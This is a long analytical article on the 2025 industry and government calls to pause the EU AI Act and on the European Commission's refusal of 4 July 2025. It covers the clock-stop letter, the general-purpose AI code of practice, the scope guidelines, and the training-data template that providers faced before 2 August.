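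Standerski also saw a risk that a postponement would give the companies helping to write the standards a reason to slow down. Critics feared that if the start date depended on the standards being finished, it would never come. A fixed postponement avoids that problem but risks ending with the standards still unfinished. Standerski described both dangers without claiming to have solved them, and asked for "long discussions".

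Standerski acknowledged that the duties for GPAI models would begin in August, which left no time for long discussions. The Commission, however, did not expect to propose its digital omnibus until the last quarter of the year. As a stopgap, Standerski suggested an informal agreement that the Commission would not take member states to court for failing to implement the rules.

An agreement not to sue governments would probably not have helped model providers, since the Commission, not the member states, supervises them. It would mostly have protected governments that were behind with their own tasks. Member states had to appoint national authorities by 2 August, and some had not yet done so.

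### Why a pause by August was unrealistic

Zenner told Andrews that any change to the AI Act would have to go back through the legislative process. Changing a word or two about dates would be quicker than a substantial revision, but the Parliament and the Council would still have to agree. Zenner found it hard to predict what the Parliament would support, and cautioned against assuming that its most vocal members represented the whole.

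The sustainability directive entered into force 50 days after the Commission proposed it. At that speed, postponing the GPAI duties before they began on 2 August would have required a Commission proposal by 13 June, one week after the telecommunications ministers met. The Commission made no such proposal. A law passed in the autumn could still have suspended the duties, but only after they had bound providers for months.

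The EU had much more time to postpone the high-risk rules, but the Council gave its final approval only on 29 June 2026, according to datenrecht.ch's *Digital Omnibus on AI auch im Rat verabschiedet* (2026), less than five weeks before the rules were due to begin.

Regulators can also give companies time without changing the law. Eduardo Ustaran, a partner at the law firm Hogan Lovells, gave Andrews the example of the two "Schrems" judgments, in which the EU's top court struck down arrangements for sending personal data to the United States. Data protection authorities then showed "a degree of tolerance" while companies found another legal basis for the transfers. The AI Act already gave GPAI providers a similar year of leeway before fines became possible, which weakened the case for an emergency law.

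Zenner was critical of the timetable and frustrated that the EU was only now debating it, because Voss and others had warned during the negotiations that the deadlines were too short. But Zenner thought the worst outcome would be for the EU to appear to give up its plans after "just a little bit of opposition".

Talks continued in the Council's working party on telecommunications, which had a follow-up to the Polish note on its agenda for 24 June, according to the Austrian Parliament's page *Follow-up on the outcomes of discussions on simplification activities* (2025). Standerski hoped that Denmark would keep the debate going when it took over the presidency in July. According to Pinsent Masons, Virkkunen said at the start of July that the Commission would decide by the end of August whether to delay the high-risk rules, and that the decision would depend on the standards. The GPAI duties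 would by then have been in force for about four weeks.

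## What the industry letters asked for, and the replies

Companies and their associations asked for more than most governments had. Germany and Sweden had based their case on late standards for high-risk systems. The business appeals of June and July 2025 also asked the EU to postpone the GPAI model duties that were only weeks away. CCIA Europe made two of these, and a group of start-up founders and investors made another. The best known, the clock-stop letter, came from the EU AI Champions Initiative, a coalition of large European companies and start-ups.

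| Date (2025) | Who asked | Length of pause | Duties covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 June | CCIA Europe | More time, with no length given | Those due in August |
| 26 June | CCIA Europe | Until the missing guidance and standards were ready | The whole Act, with the GPAI duties most urgent |
| 30 June | Founders and investors | "A well-calibrated pause" | The rollout of the Act, and the code in particular |
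| 3 July | EU AI Champions Initiative | Two years | High-risk systems and GPAI models |

### The appeals of June

On 5 June, CCIA Europe complained that the August deadline came too soon and asked for more time, in a statement that Andrews quoted. Three weeks later, as EU leaders met in Brussels for their summit, it urged them to have the Commission postpone the Act "until all missing elements are in place". "Europe cannot lead on AI with one foot on the brake," said Daniel Friedlaender, the head of its office.

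CCIA Europe did not propose an end date for the pause. It wanted one lasting "as long as necessary standards remain unavailable or delayed", and harmonised standards for GPAI models were still a few years away. It may have been thinking only of the standards for high-risk systems. But it singled out the GPAI duties as rules that still lacked guidance, so on a literal reading those duties would have stayed suspended long after the code arrived.

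Many of CCIA Europe's members had a direct stake in those duties. Agence Europe described the group as representing large, mainly American companies such as Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google, several of which develop GPAI models. On the day the telecommunications ministers met, the US Chamber of Commerce had also backed a delay. Helzer and Torres (2025), writing for the Chamber, called the Act's language "overly broad" and its obligations unclear.

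The founders' letter grew out of Sweden's call for a pause. Johannes Schildt, who founded the Swedish healthcare company Kry, started drafting it shortly after Ulf Kristersson made that call, according to Sifted's *Startups and VCs call on EU to pause AI Act rollout* (2025). Within days, Schildt had the support of close to 30 people, including Anton Osika of Lovable, Steffen Tjerrild of Synthesia and the investor Harry Stebbings. FinTech Weekly's *EU AI Act Faces Backlash from Startup Leaders Demanding Implementation Pause* gives the number as over 30, and Caroli and Uuk give it as 33, so a few people probably signed later.

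The founders called the existing plan a "rushed ticking time bomb" and complained that the code was "incomplete" and "still being debated". They presented the pause as a way to get a workable plan, not to scrap the law. They did not specify how long the pause should last, at least in the passages that these three accounts quote.

Founders who supported a pause wanted different things from it. In Sifted's *Startups rally against AI Act ahead of crunch EU meeting* (2025), Oscar Höglund of the music company Epidemic Sound worried that the code might weaken the copyright duties, and wanted time to protect artists better. Karl Rosander of the drone maker Nordic Air Defence said the whole Act had to be "rethought" because the Commission had proposed it before the war in Ukraine and the rise of generative AI. John Diklev, who runs an energy company, complained that the Act did too little for clean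 power.

Some of their worries also had little to do with the August duties. Alexandru Voica of Synthesia feared that, without a common baseline, each member state would "interpret and enforce divergent rules". That could not happen with GPAI models in the way he described, because only the Commission supervises them. His fear makes more sense for the rules on high-risk systems, which national authorities mostly enforce and which were still thirteen months away.

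### The request for two years

The clock-stop letter of 3 July was more specific. Its signatories asked Commission president Ursula von der Leyen and three commissioners, including Virkkunen, for a two-year "clock-stop" that would begin before the Act's main obligations took effect. The pause would cover obligations "on e.g. high-risk AI systems", due from August 2026, and those for GPAI models, due from August 2025. The "e.g." leaves room for other parts of the Act, but the signatories named none.

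They welcomed recent talk of postponing the Act's "enforcement", but they asked for the duties themselves to be postponed, until August 2027 for GPAI models and August 2028 for high-risk systems in sensitive areas.

A two-year pause would have changed nothing for GPAI models already on the market, because the Act gave them until August 2027 to comply and the signatories did not ask to move that date. The pause would have helped providers releasing new models, by giving those models the same grace period as existing ones.

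The letter also came too late to have the effect its signatories wanted. Even if a proposal made that day had passed as quickly as the sustainability directive, it would have become law only on 22 August, almost three weeks after the GPAI duties began. The Commission made no such proposal, and its spokesperson rejected any pause the next day, as IAPP's *European Commission holds firm on AI Act implementation timeline* reports.

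### Who signed, and who did not

Press reports gave different numbers of signatories. Kroet, in *Europe's top CEOs call for Commission to slow down on AI Act*, reported more than 40 companies. Heise's *Almost 50 European company bosses call for pause in AI Act implementation* reported the heads of 46 companies, forums and associations, and Quinn, in *Tech Leaders Call to ‘Stop the Clock’ on EU AI Act*, reported 49 business leaders. The list on the EU AI Champions Initiative's website has 58 names.

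Late signatures explain most of the difference. An early list in RCR Wireless' *Major European enterprises urge EU to ‘stop the clock’ on AI Act* has 50 entries, all still on the longer one. The eight additions are six companies (Autone, Circus, CM.com, Freepik, Photoroom and TNG) and two associations, one for the aerospace and defence industry and one for Dutch start-ups. Four of the original 50 entries were also associations or the initiative itself, which leaves 46 companies. Caroli and Uuk may have based their figure of 46 chief executives on this count.

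Kroet also named Siemens among the signatories, but the signatory was Christian Bruch of Siemens Energy, a separate company that makes power equipment. Alphabet and Meta are not on the list either. InnovationAus' *Tech lobby group urges EU leaders to pause AI Act* notes that they belong to CCIA Europe, so they were linked to the call of 26 June but not to this one.

General Catalyst, an American venture capital firm, leads the EU AI Champions Initiative. The initiative started at the Paris AI summit in February 2025 with more than 60 companies and now claims the support of over 110 organisations. SiliconANGLE (2025) put the coalition behind the letter at 110 companies. The letter has roughly half that many names, so the coalition's size overstates how many companies asked for the pause.

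Jeannette zu Fürstenberg signed on the initiative's behalf. A venture capital firm has an obvious interest in lighter rules for start-ups, but that does not make the signatories' support less genuine. They include the heads of Airbus, ASML, BNP Paribas, Mercedes-Benz and TotalEnergies, who probably formed their own views on regulation.

Very few of the signatories build GPAI models. Mistral develops large language models and Black Forest Labs develops image generators. ElevenLabs, which makes synthetic voices, and a few others train their own models, but whether those counted as general-purpose depended partly on guidelines the Commission had not yet published. Most of the rest are banks, manufacturers, retailers and software companies that use AI or build products on other companies' models, so the GPAI duties would not normally bind them.

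They still had reasons to care. A company that modifies another company's model can become a provider itself, and in early July it was still unclear how much modification that would take. In Sifted's *Mistral, Black Forest Labs join calls to pause AI Act* (2025), Hugo Weber of Mirakl, a French e-commerce software company whose founder signed, also said that European companies would have to make do with worse models if American developers withheld their newest ones from the EU.

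Weber said Mirakl was "comfortable with 90%" of the law. Weber's main complaint was that nobody could explain when a company has changed an AI system enough to become its provider rather than its deployer, the Act's word for a user. That is a good argument for guidance on systems, but a much weaker one for exempting developers like OpenAI from their duties until 2027.

A pause might have hurt many of the signatories. Article 53 obliges providers to share information about their models, and a company adding a chatbot to its software would have had to wait up to two more years for it. The signatories did not mention this drawback.

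### The opponents' replies

On 9 July a group of organisations and academics asked the Commission to reject any delay. EDRi's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025) lists 43 organisations and nine individuals. Kroet (2025) reported over 50 organisations, but EDRi's summary, *Open letter* (2025), correctly gives 52 as the total including experts and academics. The signatories included EDRi itself, a digital rights network, as well as Amnesty International, the European Consumer Organisation and Corporate Europe Observatory.

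Their main worry was the digital omnibus, a package of changes to EU technology law that the Commission was preparing. They opposed both delaying the AI Act and reopening its text, and asked for an impact assessment and a public consultation before any proposal. They also wanted the AI Office to set up the Act's advisory forum, which was meant to give civil society a formal say but did not yet exist. They said little about whether a GPAI provider could be ready by August.

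Caroli and Uuk answered that question more directly in an openly exasperated article on 10 July, hours before the code came out. They accused industry of moving from dialogue "into the realm of propaganda" and pointed out that Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral, had said three months earlier that regulation was not Europe's problem. Mensch could have changed his mind, or have thought the timetable was a problem even if the law was not. Mistral later signed the code.

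Across their appeals, businesses calling for a pause argued that the official guidance was missing and that companies could not comply without it. They also said that unclear rules were driving away investment, and that a pause would give the EU time to finish the standards and simplify the law.

### The missing guidance

The claim about missing guidance was true on 3 July, when providers had no code, no guidelines on who fell within the rules and no template for summarising training data. A week later they had the code, whose absence the signatories calling for a clock-stop had specifically complained about.

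On the day the code was published, CCIA Europe still wanted more time. It found it "troubling" that the guidelines were missing and said companies needed "a fair compliance window". But much of its criticism was now about the code's content. Boniface de Champris called the safety measures, such as those on external evaluations of models, "overly prescriptive" and objected to the code's complaint-handling mechanisms for copyright.

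De Champris also said that signatories would be "at a disadvantage compared to non-signatories". If so, companies had a reason not to sign, but that alone was no reason for the EU to suspend the legal duties, which bind both groups.

The standards for high-risk systems were a bigger problem, and the two sides blamed each other. The EDRi letter called the industry's argument "especially regrettable" because, it said, industry was mainly responsible for the delay in writing the standards. It supported its criticism of the standard-setting process with Corporate Europe Observatory's research on industry influence.

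Industry influence over the committees does not prove that companies slowed them down, and the letter contains no evidence that Airbus or Carrefour did. A small company waiting for a standard also cannot control how fast others write it. Still, the accusation adds weight to Standerski's worry that a postponement could reward slow work on the standards.

### Complying without the code

The founders made the strongest claim that the rules were not ready, writing that "companies cannot comply with rules that don't yet exist in workable form". Caroli and Uuk replied that the rules did exist, in Articles 53 and 55. The code was a voluntary aid, and a provider could show compliance another way.

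Legislators had also planned for a late code. Article 56 lets the Commission write common rules instead, which is good evidence that legislators meant the duties to start even without a code, though this was little comfort to a provider in July.

Whether a provider could comply depended on the duty. A developer could make a decent attempt at technical documentation or a copyright policy using the text of the Act and the published drafts, though it might have to change them later. The founders' claim was close to literally true for the training-data summary, because Article 53 requires providers to use the AI Office's template, and the Office had not published one by 30 June.

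That problem justified some leniency on the summary until providers had a template. A two-year delay would have been far too long, and the other duties did not depend on the template.

On safety, Caroli and Uuk argued that the most advanced developers were already doing much of what would be in the code. Many followed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, voluntary promises companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the leading developers, had acknowledged in February that the code largely matched best practice. Caroli and Uuk accepted that companies had further to go on transparency and copyright. They thought any provider could manage it, but that "the willingness to do it" seemed to be missing.

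This was plausible for Google or OpenAI but is harder to judge for a smaller provider with a new model and one lawyer. The safety duties would usually not apply to such a provider, but the copyright duty would. Julia Elf, Schildt's co-founder at a new company, told Sifted that large companies could afford compliance and legal departments while start-ups could not. Most start-ups, however, do not place their own GPAI models on the market, so the August duties fell mainly on the few that do.

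Companies also had a year before they could be fined. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, told Kroet on the day of the clock-stop letter that officials were considering the end of 2025 for implementing the code. Enforcement would begin well after that, in 2026 for new models and 2027 for existing ones. Caroli and Uuk took this to mean that signatories would get time to put the code into practice and the regulator would talk to companies before investigating them.

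The year without fines made it much less risky for companies to comply imperfectly at first, but the duties still applied. A careful company would not want its lawyers to approve a known breach just because the penalty was a year away. The Commission had also not promised to overlook breaches from that year, so companies had less certainty than a later start date would have given them.

### Investment and the "two-thirds" survey

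Business groups argued that unclear rules would cost Europe investment. CCIA Europe said the Commission expected AI to add €3.4 trillion to the EU economy by 2030, and warned that a rushed start would endanger that gain. It did not estimate how much of the gain the AI Act's timetable would put at risk. The founders expected some start-ups to move elsewhere and investors to avoid European companies.

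The most widely quoted figure, that more than two-thirds of European businesses struggled to understand their responsibilities under the AI Act, came from a survey. In a report republished by InnovationAus, Reuters added the figure to its coverage of CCIA Europe's 26 June call and attributed it to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. CCIA Europe had not used it in its own statement.

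Amazon's *AI adoption outpaces early mobile phone uptake* gives the exact figure as 68%. Amazon also reported that businesses unsure of the rules planned to invest 28% less in AI over the next year than businesses that understood them. Digital Watch's *EU AI Act challenges 68% of European businesses, AWS report finds* names the research firm Strand Partners alongside AWS.

Strand Partners' *Detailed Methodology* describes an earlier edition of the survey. For that edition, the firm recruited 14,111 founders, chief executives and other top managers through online panels, about 1,000 in each of 14 countries, and adjusted the results to match the mix of businesses. Three of the countries, Norway, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, are outside the EU. The 2025 edition may have differed in its details.

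The figure is weak evidence about the GPAI duties, although the sample is large and there is no reason to doubt that many managers found the Act confusing. Few companies worldwide develop GPAI models, so nearly all the respondents must have been actual or potential users of AI. Many would have had few obligations under the Act, and some may have been confused because it hardly applied to them.

The investment gap is also a comparison between two groups of businesses. Those that understand the Act may be larger or have more AI experts, and might have planned to spend more anyway. Amazon's summary does not show that clearer rules would close the gap, and even if they would, pausing the Act is different from clarifying it. According to the same research, the share of businesses using AI consistently had meanwhile risen from about 33% to 42% in a year. Adoption could perhaps have grown faster,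 but the Act does not appear to have stopped its growth.

Amazon also had an interest in the answer, since it sells AI services and belongs to CCIA Europe. It used the survey to ask governments for lower compliance costs and more harmonised rules. It put the cost of compliance at 40% of IT spending, a figure that almost certainly covers more than the AI Act, since most of the Act did not yet apply.

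Opponents of a pause offered no better evidence for their own claims about investment. Caroli and Uuk wrote that further delay would "deter investment and innovation" and undermine legal certainty, but did not try to measure either effect. They also cited surveys in which large majorities in France, Germany and Spain wanted the Commission to keep to its plan, but gave neither the figures nor the wording of the questions.

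Both sides appealed to certainty. Patrick Van Eecke, a lawyer at Cooley, told SiliconANGLE that certainty was "the most important thing for industry" and that the Act failed to provide it. A fixed two-year delay would have given companies a start date for their duties. But the clock-stop signatories also wanted the EU to change the rules during those two years, so companies would not have known what they had to do by that date.

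### What the extra time was for

The clock-stop signatories wanted the pause to allow both "reasonable implementation by companies" and "further simplification of the new rules". They did not explain why this would take two years. The EU had just given companies the same period for sustainability reporting, and Czechia had suggested it for the AI Act.

A long delay made practical sense for high-risk systems because the standards would not be ready until well into 2026, and companies would then need time to apply them. Stephanie Leonard of the navigation company TomTom, whose co-founder Harold Goddijn signed both letters, told Sifted there would be "chaos" if the Act took effect without agreed standards. The EU eventually postponed the high-risk rules by 16 months for sensitive areas and 12 months for regulated products. CCIA Europe (2026) called this "the bare minimum" and was disappointed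 that negotiators had rejected several of the Commission's proposed simplifications.

The two-year pause had no such basis for GPAI models. Their code came out a week after the letter, and nobody expected the missing guidelines to take until 2027. Standards for these models might not have been ready even by then. The pause's remaining purpose was simplification, which is what alarmed its opponents.

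The signatories of the EDRi letter pointed to the sustainability laws, which the EU had first delayed and was now weakening. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, had opened an inquiry into how the Commission had prepared those changes. The signatories feared that even "targeted changes" to digital laws would end the same way. The companies had openly asked for both a delay and simpler rules, so this was a reasonable reading of their aims, though simplifying a law need not weaken it. The clear line Weber requested between providers and deployers, for instance, would have made the Act easier to follow without removing any protection.

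Caroli and Uuk argued that a pause would also have been unfair to companies that had already prepared. A provider that had spent the spring documenting its models and hiring safety staff would have borne costs that slower competitors could avoid for two years. Some of that work would have been useful anyway, so not all of the spending would have been wasted. But if the EU had postponed the duties a month before they began, companies would have had less reason to prepare early for its next deadline.

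In the European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *Joint Letter*, smaller technology companies asked the Commission to delay enforcement of the high-risk obligations because most of the AI standards meant to explain them were late. Their request did not include a delay for GPAI models.

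## The Commission's refusal of 4 July 2025

The Commission responded to the calls for a pause on Friday 4 July, the day after the clock-stop letter. At the daily press briefing in Brussels, a Bloomberg reporter asked for an update on the Act's timetable, given that businesses and "a few member countries" wanted to stop the clock. The reporter also asked when the Commission would finally say yes or no.

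Thomas Regnier, the Commission's spokesperson on digital matters, replied, "There is no stop the clock. There is no grace period." In a third short sentence he ruled out a pause as well, according to the transcript of the *Midday press briefing from 04/07/2025* (European Commission, 2025).

Regnier said the Commission refused because the dates are set in the law. The prohibitions had applied since February, the GPAI duties would start in August, and the high-risk rules would follow in August 2026. Regnier said there was "very little we can do about it" because the Parliament and the Council had adopted those deadlines and the Commission had to enforce them.

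Regnier then listed what the Commission could do within those limits:

- It would present the code in the coming days, and could discuss when the code would be "implemented". It was considering the end of the year.
- It would propose a simplification omnibus later in 2025, which could deal with complaints about administrative burdens.
- It would offer companies help through an AI Act service desk.

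Regnier told the briefing that the Commission had already set up the service desk. In a LinkedIn post the same day, he wrote that the Commission was still setting it up, according to PYMNTS's *European Commission Says It Won’t Delay Implementation of AI Act* (2025). Of the three offers, only the code was sure to reach providers before their duties began on 2 August.

Regnier spent the rest of his answer on industrial policy. He mentioned the 76 applications from 16 member states to host "AI gigafactories" (very large computing centres for AI) and asked everyone to "pull in the same direction". This may have reassured companies about the EU's ambitions, but it did not help them comply with the Act.

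### The "end of 2025" statement

The offer about the code repeated what Regnier had said on 3 July, which several news outlets had misunderstood. He had said that the AI Board was discussing "the timing to implement the Code of Practice", with the end of 2025 under consideration.

Cyprus Mail (2025) took this to mean that the guidance itself "may come at the end of the year", and called it a six-month delay, though it would have been nearly eight months from the May deadline. PYMNTS made the same mistake in its headline, *European Commission Delays Release of AI Act's Code of Practice* (2025). PYMNTS cited Reuters, so the error probably came from an early version of the Reuters story.

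A fuller version, Reuters' *Code of practice to help firms comply with AI rules* (2025), sets out the Commission's plan. The Commission would present the code within days, and companies would sign it in August. Only the date when the code would start to apply was moving, probably to the end of 2025. The Commission published the code on 10 July, a week after the statement.

The misreading is understandable because to "implement" a code can mean to introduce it or to carry it out, and the sentence that most outlets quoted did not mention publication. Another delay would also not have been surprising, since the code was already two months late and business leaders had complained about its absence that same day.

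Regnier had also told Kroet that the end of 2025 would be "well ahead of the AI Act's enforcement deadlines", which Cyprus Mail did not include. This made the meaning clearer, because the comparison makes sense if companies were to start applying the code at the end of 2025, several months before the Commission could fine them.

PYMNTS repeated the mistake in its article on the refusal, writing that the Commission might not release the code until the end of the year, although Regnier had just said at the briefing that it would come within days.

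When the Bloomberg reporter asked what "implementation" meant in practice, Regnier replied that companies would be able to sign the code, and that "by when the signatories want to commit to that, this can be discussed". This was also unclear, because it could refer to the date on which companies sign or the date from which they have to keep their promises. The second is more likely, because the Commission already expected signatures in August. Caroli and Uuk reached the same conclusion the following week.

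A later start for the code would have given signatories more time to adopt its particular methods, such as its procedures for copyright complaints, without changing the legal duties.

The extra time would have disadvantaged companies that build products on other firms' models. Nick Moës, head of The Future Society, an AI advocacy group, told Reuters that the code makes clear what quality these customers can expect. If signatories had started applying it in December, their customers might have had to wait until then for that clarity.

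### The decision Virkkunen had promised

Another reporter at the briefing pointed out that Regnier's answer did not fit an interview Virkkunen had given to Politico that week. According to the reporter, Virkkunen had made three statements:

- The standards for the AI Act would be ready "next month".
- The Commission would decide next month whether to stop the clock, depending on the state of the standards.
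- Companies should have one year to comply after the standards were final.

Other accounts support the statement about a decision, which would concern only the high-risk rules. That week, Roccia wrote in *A view from Brussels*, a commentary for the privacy association IAPP, that Virkkunen had promised a decision by late August, "turning rumors into real prospects".

The reporter said the claim about the standards was wrong, because nobody expected them before summer 2026. The delay had been public since April, when Kroet (2025) reported in *EU Commission ready to step in if AI standards delayed* that the Commission might offer "alternative solutions" in the meantime. Virkkunen may have been thinking of the original August deadline, or the reporter may have shortened a more careful remark.

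The promise of a full year for companies was harder to reconcile with the refusal. Virkkunen's position, as the reporter described it, already implied a postponement of about a year. If the standards came in the summer of 2026 and companies then had a year to apply them, the high-risk rules could not start until the summer of 2027, yet Regnier had just described August 2026 as a legal deadline.

Regnier said that the Commission does not write the standards and that "they will be ready when they will be ready". When the reporter asked again whether a decision would come next month, Regnier talked about the standards instead. He replied that if Virkkunen said they would be ready next month, "we'll take it from there".

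IAPP (2025) overstated the case when it wrote that Regnier had "ended speculation" about a delay. The same afternoon, *Decision to pause EU AI Act may come at next AI Board* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the EU might decide on 18 September whether to delay parts of the Act. Bertuzzi later told Jahangir that the Commission would give the AI Board several options in September and that ministers would probably approve the outcome in October. He thought the most likely result was a pause of around one year for the high-risk requirements.

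By the end of August, the Commission had not decided whether to postpone the AI Act. On 6 August, *Time is ticking to stop the clock on the EU AI Act* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that nobody expected a decision before September and described companies as being in "regulatory limbo". On 29 August, *Decision on EU AI Act postponement to come 'very, very soon'* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the decision was still due "very, very soon".

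### What the Commission refused

Much of the confusion arose because people used "pause", "delay" and "grace period" for different things. A company could have received more time in several ways, and the Commission did not give the same answer to all of them.

| Possible relief | Who could grant it | Commission's position in early July |
|---|---|---|
| Later application date for GPAI duties | Parliament and Council, after a Commission proposal | Refused |
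| Later application dates for high-risk rules | Parliament and Council, after a Commission proposal | Refused by Regnier, but Virkkunen promised a decision by late August |
| Softer enforcement of GPAI duties | Commission | Denied by Regnier, but offered to signatories in private |
| Later start for the code | Commission and signatories, after talks in the AI Board | Open to discussion |

The Commission was firmest in refusing to delay the GPAI duties, which the clock-stop signatories had asked it to postpone by two years. In August, Marcelin and Apraxine similarly told members of the European Parliament that the legal deadlines would stay, but that the Commission was willing to discuss when the code would start.

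Regnier's words on the high-risk rules are best read as describing the Commission's position that day. The Commission had not proposed a postponement, so there was no pause, but it had not ruled one out. Agence Europe's headline for *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door* was more careful than most, since it limited the refusal to a "generalised" grace period and added "at this stage".

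The Commission proposed later dates for the high-risk rules four and a half months after the briefing, even though Regnier had applied its legal argument against a delay to the August 2026 deadline as well. The GPAI date did not change, as the current wording of *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* on ai-act-law.eu confirms.

Regnier gave this absolute answer while the Commission was still considering a delay to part of the law. His reasons are unclear, but one likely reason is that the code was about to come out, and a vague answer would have given companies another reason to wait before signing. Virkkunen had already warned in June that talk of a pause made them less willing to engage.

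Wider politics may also have influenced the refusal. Roccia noted that the EU was defending its digital rules as "non-negotiable" while a trade war with the United States loomed, and that von der Leyen faced a vote of no confidence in the Parliament the following week. Retreating on the AI Act then would have looked weak. Regnier mentioned neither the trade war nor the vote at the briefing, so this is only a guess about the Commission's motives.

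### Whether a pause was still possible

Regnier's legal argument was partly right, because the Commission cannot suspend an EU regulation by announcing that it no longer applies. If Regnier had declared a pause that day, the GPAI duties would still have become binding on 2 August.

The Commission had more power over the dates than "very little we can do" suggests. Because the deadlines were in legislation, it could not change them alone, but it could have proposed new dates to the Parliament and the Council, as it had for the sustainability rules. That legal constraint does not explain why it chose not to.

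By 4 July, time was the bigger obstacle. Only 29 days remained until 2 August, and even the fast-tracked sustainability directive had taken 50 days to enter into force.

The EU can move faster in an emergency. In April 2020, early in the Covid-19 pandemic, it postponed its new medical device rules by a year, about three weeks after the Commission proposed the change. A GPAI pause before August was therefore legally possible, but it would have needed a finished proposal almost immediately, and governments and members of the Parliament willing to approve it with hardly any debate.

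In July 2025, governments disagreed about whether to pause anything, and most of those that wanted a delay were mainly worried about high-risk systems. The clock-stop signatories wanted a two-year delay. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, said at an IAPP event that a delay would be "acceptable", but that a long one would deprive the law of "the momentum it needs to work".

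The law that later moved the high-risk dates took much longer, almost seven months. The Commission proposed it on 19 November 2025 and the Parliament voted for it on 16 June 2026, according to Sidley's *EU Lawmakers Reach Provisional Agreement to Delay Key EU AI Act Obligations* (2026). The comparison is a little unfair, because that law also changed some of the Act's content, and a short text that changed only dates would have given legislators less to argue over.

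The Commission could still have proposed a suspension in July and hoped for approval in the autumn. This would probably have made things worse for providers at first. Their duties would have started on schedule while the Commission was trying to suspend them, and each company would have had to guess whether the proposal would pass. Those that spent money on compliance might have learned a few months later that they could have waited.

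The refusal on 4 July changed little in practice for GPAI models. The high-risk rules were thirteen months away, so the Commission could refuse in July and still change its mind later.

### Whether there was "no grace period"

The Act already contained something close to a grace period, since it allowed no fines in the first year and set a later deadline for existing models. "There is no grace period" was therefore the least accurate part of Regnier's answer. The Commission itself publicised both dates six days after the briefing, when it released the code.

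Regnier knew these dates, since he had cited them to Kroet the day before. He presumably meant that companies would get no extra time beyond what legislators had given them. Reuters reported the refusal in much the same way in *Artificial intelligence rules to go ahead, no pause, EU Commission says* (Foo, 2025), as a commitment to the timeline that legislators and governments had agreed.

Even on that reading, the denial is hard to reconcile with what the Commission was saying in private. On 30 June it briefed member states on the code, and in its presentation it promised signatories a grace period "due to delays and technical challenges", according to Bertuzzi (2025) in *AI model providers signing EU code of practice to get grace period*. The idea was clearly more than a rumour, though Kroet's sources described it on 2 July as still under consideration, so officials may not have made a final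 decision by the time Regnier spoke.

The Commission soon changed its public position. Bertuzzi told Jahangir that by 13 July the Commission had "basically" admitted the grace period after press reports. On 22 July, Bertuzzi (2025) wrote in *What a grace period for AI companies means* that the Commission had first denied the grace period existed but had "at last" confirmed it.

Regnier's wording is defensible. He was answering a question about stopping the clock, and a regulator's leniency does not stop it. A signatory that missed a duty would still be breaking the law, however patient the AI Office chose to be, so in that legal sense new models had no grace period.

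Google, for one, had a more practical question, which was whether it would have time to adapt to documents it had not yet seen. Companies that signed the code did get time to adapt. Regnier had hinted at this, because letting signatories start applying the code at the end of the year would give them several months, although the three short sentences on their own suggested the opposite.

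## What providers had to decide between 10 July and 2 August 2025

Providers had 23 days between the code's publication and the start of the duties it explains, a quarter of the 92 days that the AI Act's legislators had planned. The period ended on a Saturday and included only 16 working days, in the middle of the European summer holidays. The code was the first of four documents that providers were waiting for.

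| Document | Date | Days before 2 August | What it settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code of practice | 10 July | 23 | What a signatory promises to do |
| Guidelines on GPAI models | 18 July | 15 | Which models and companies the duties cover |
| Template for summarising training data | 24 July | 9 | What every provider must publish about its data |
| Adequacy assessment | 1 August | 1 | Whether following the code would count as a way to show compliance |

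Some companies may have had slightly more time with the code. In *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, Andrews quotes a letter in which members of the European Parliament complained that "most providers reportedly received the full text of the final draft" while nobody had consulted the Parliament. The head start was probably short, since the text was still changing in its last weeks.

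### Finding out whether the duties applied

The law firm Skadden (2025) advised companies to work out whether the GPAI duties covered them and, if so, whether to sign the code. The duties clearly covered OpenAI and Google. Smaller developers needed the guidelines to find out whether they were covered, and the European Commission announced these on 18 July in *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). The AI Office had invited companies to sign the code on 17 July.

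Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. In April the Commission had proposed a threshold ten times lower. It raised the figure because the models below 10^23 on its list of examples came from academic groups and non-profits, which had trained them only for research. A company whose text model had taken 5 × 10^22 operations was therefore above the proposed threshold for three months, and learned two weeks before the duties began that it was probably exempt.

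The test is only indicative. A model that transcribes speech falls outside the rules even if its training took 10^24 operations, because it can do only one narrow kind of task. The rules can also cover a smaller model if its abilities are unusually broad.

The guidelines also clarified when a company that modifies another firm's model becomes a provider itself, a question that had worried many companies. According to the European Commission's FAQ on the guidelines, this happens only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. If the original took 3 × 10^24 operations, the changes would have to take more than 10^24. Even then, the company has to document only its changes and the new training data. Very few of the banks, retailers and manufacturers behind the clock-stop letter would ever come near the threshold, so the guidelines removed most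 of their uncertainty about GPAI models 15 days after they had asked for a two-year pause.

The guidelines are not legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission said it would base its enforcement on them, so a provider had good reason to rely on them.

### The template and the adequacy assessment

Article 53 requires signatories and non-signatories alike to use the template, so a provider could decide whether to sign the code without it. But a company planning a release in August needed it urgently. The template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) requires a provider to name the large public datasets it used, describe how its web crawlers behaved, and list the top 10% of the internet domains it scraped, ranked by how much content each supplied. Small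 and medium-sized companies need to list only the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower.

A provider could compile that list in nine days if it had kept good records of its crawling, but could struggle otherwise. For models on the market before 2 August, the Commission allows providers to leave gaps they cannot fill, provided they explain them. The explanatory notice has no similar allowance for later models, even though a developer releasing one in August would have collected most of the data long before it saw the template.

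The adequacy assessment was more directly connected to signing. Providers can rely on the code to demonstrate compliance only if the AI Office and the AI Board have found it adequate. When the code came out, it was unclear whether they would finish the assessment before August (Kroet, 2025, *EU waiting for companies to sign delayed AI Code*). Twelve days later, King & Spalding, in *No ‘Stop the Clock’ For the EU AI Act* (2025), still expected approval "by the end of 2025" and thought the Commission would invite companies to sign only after that.

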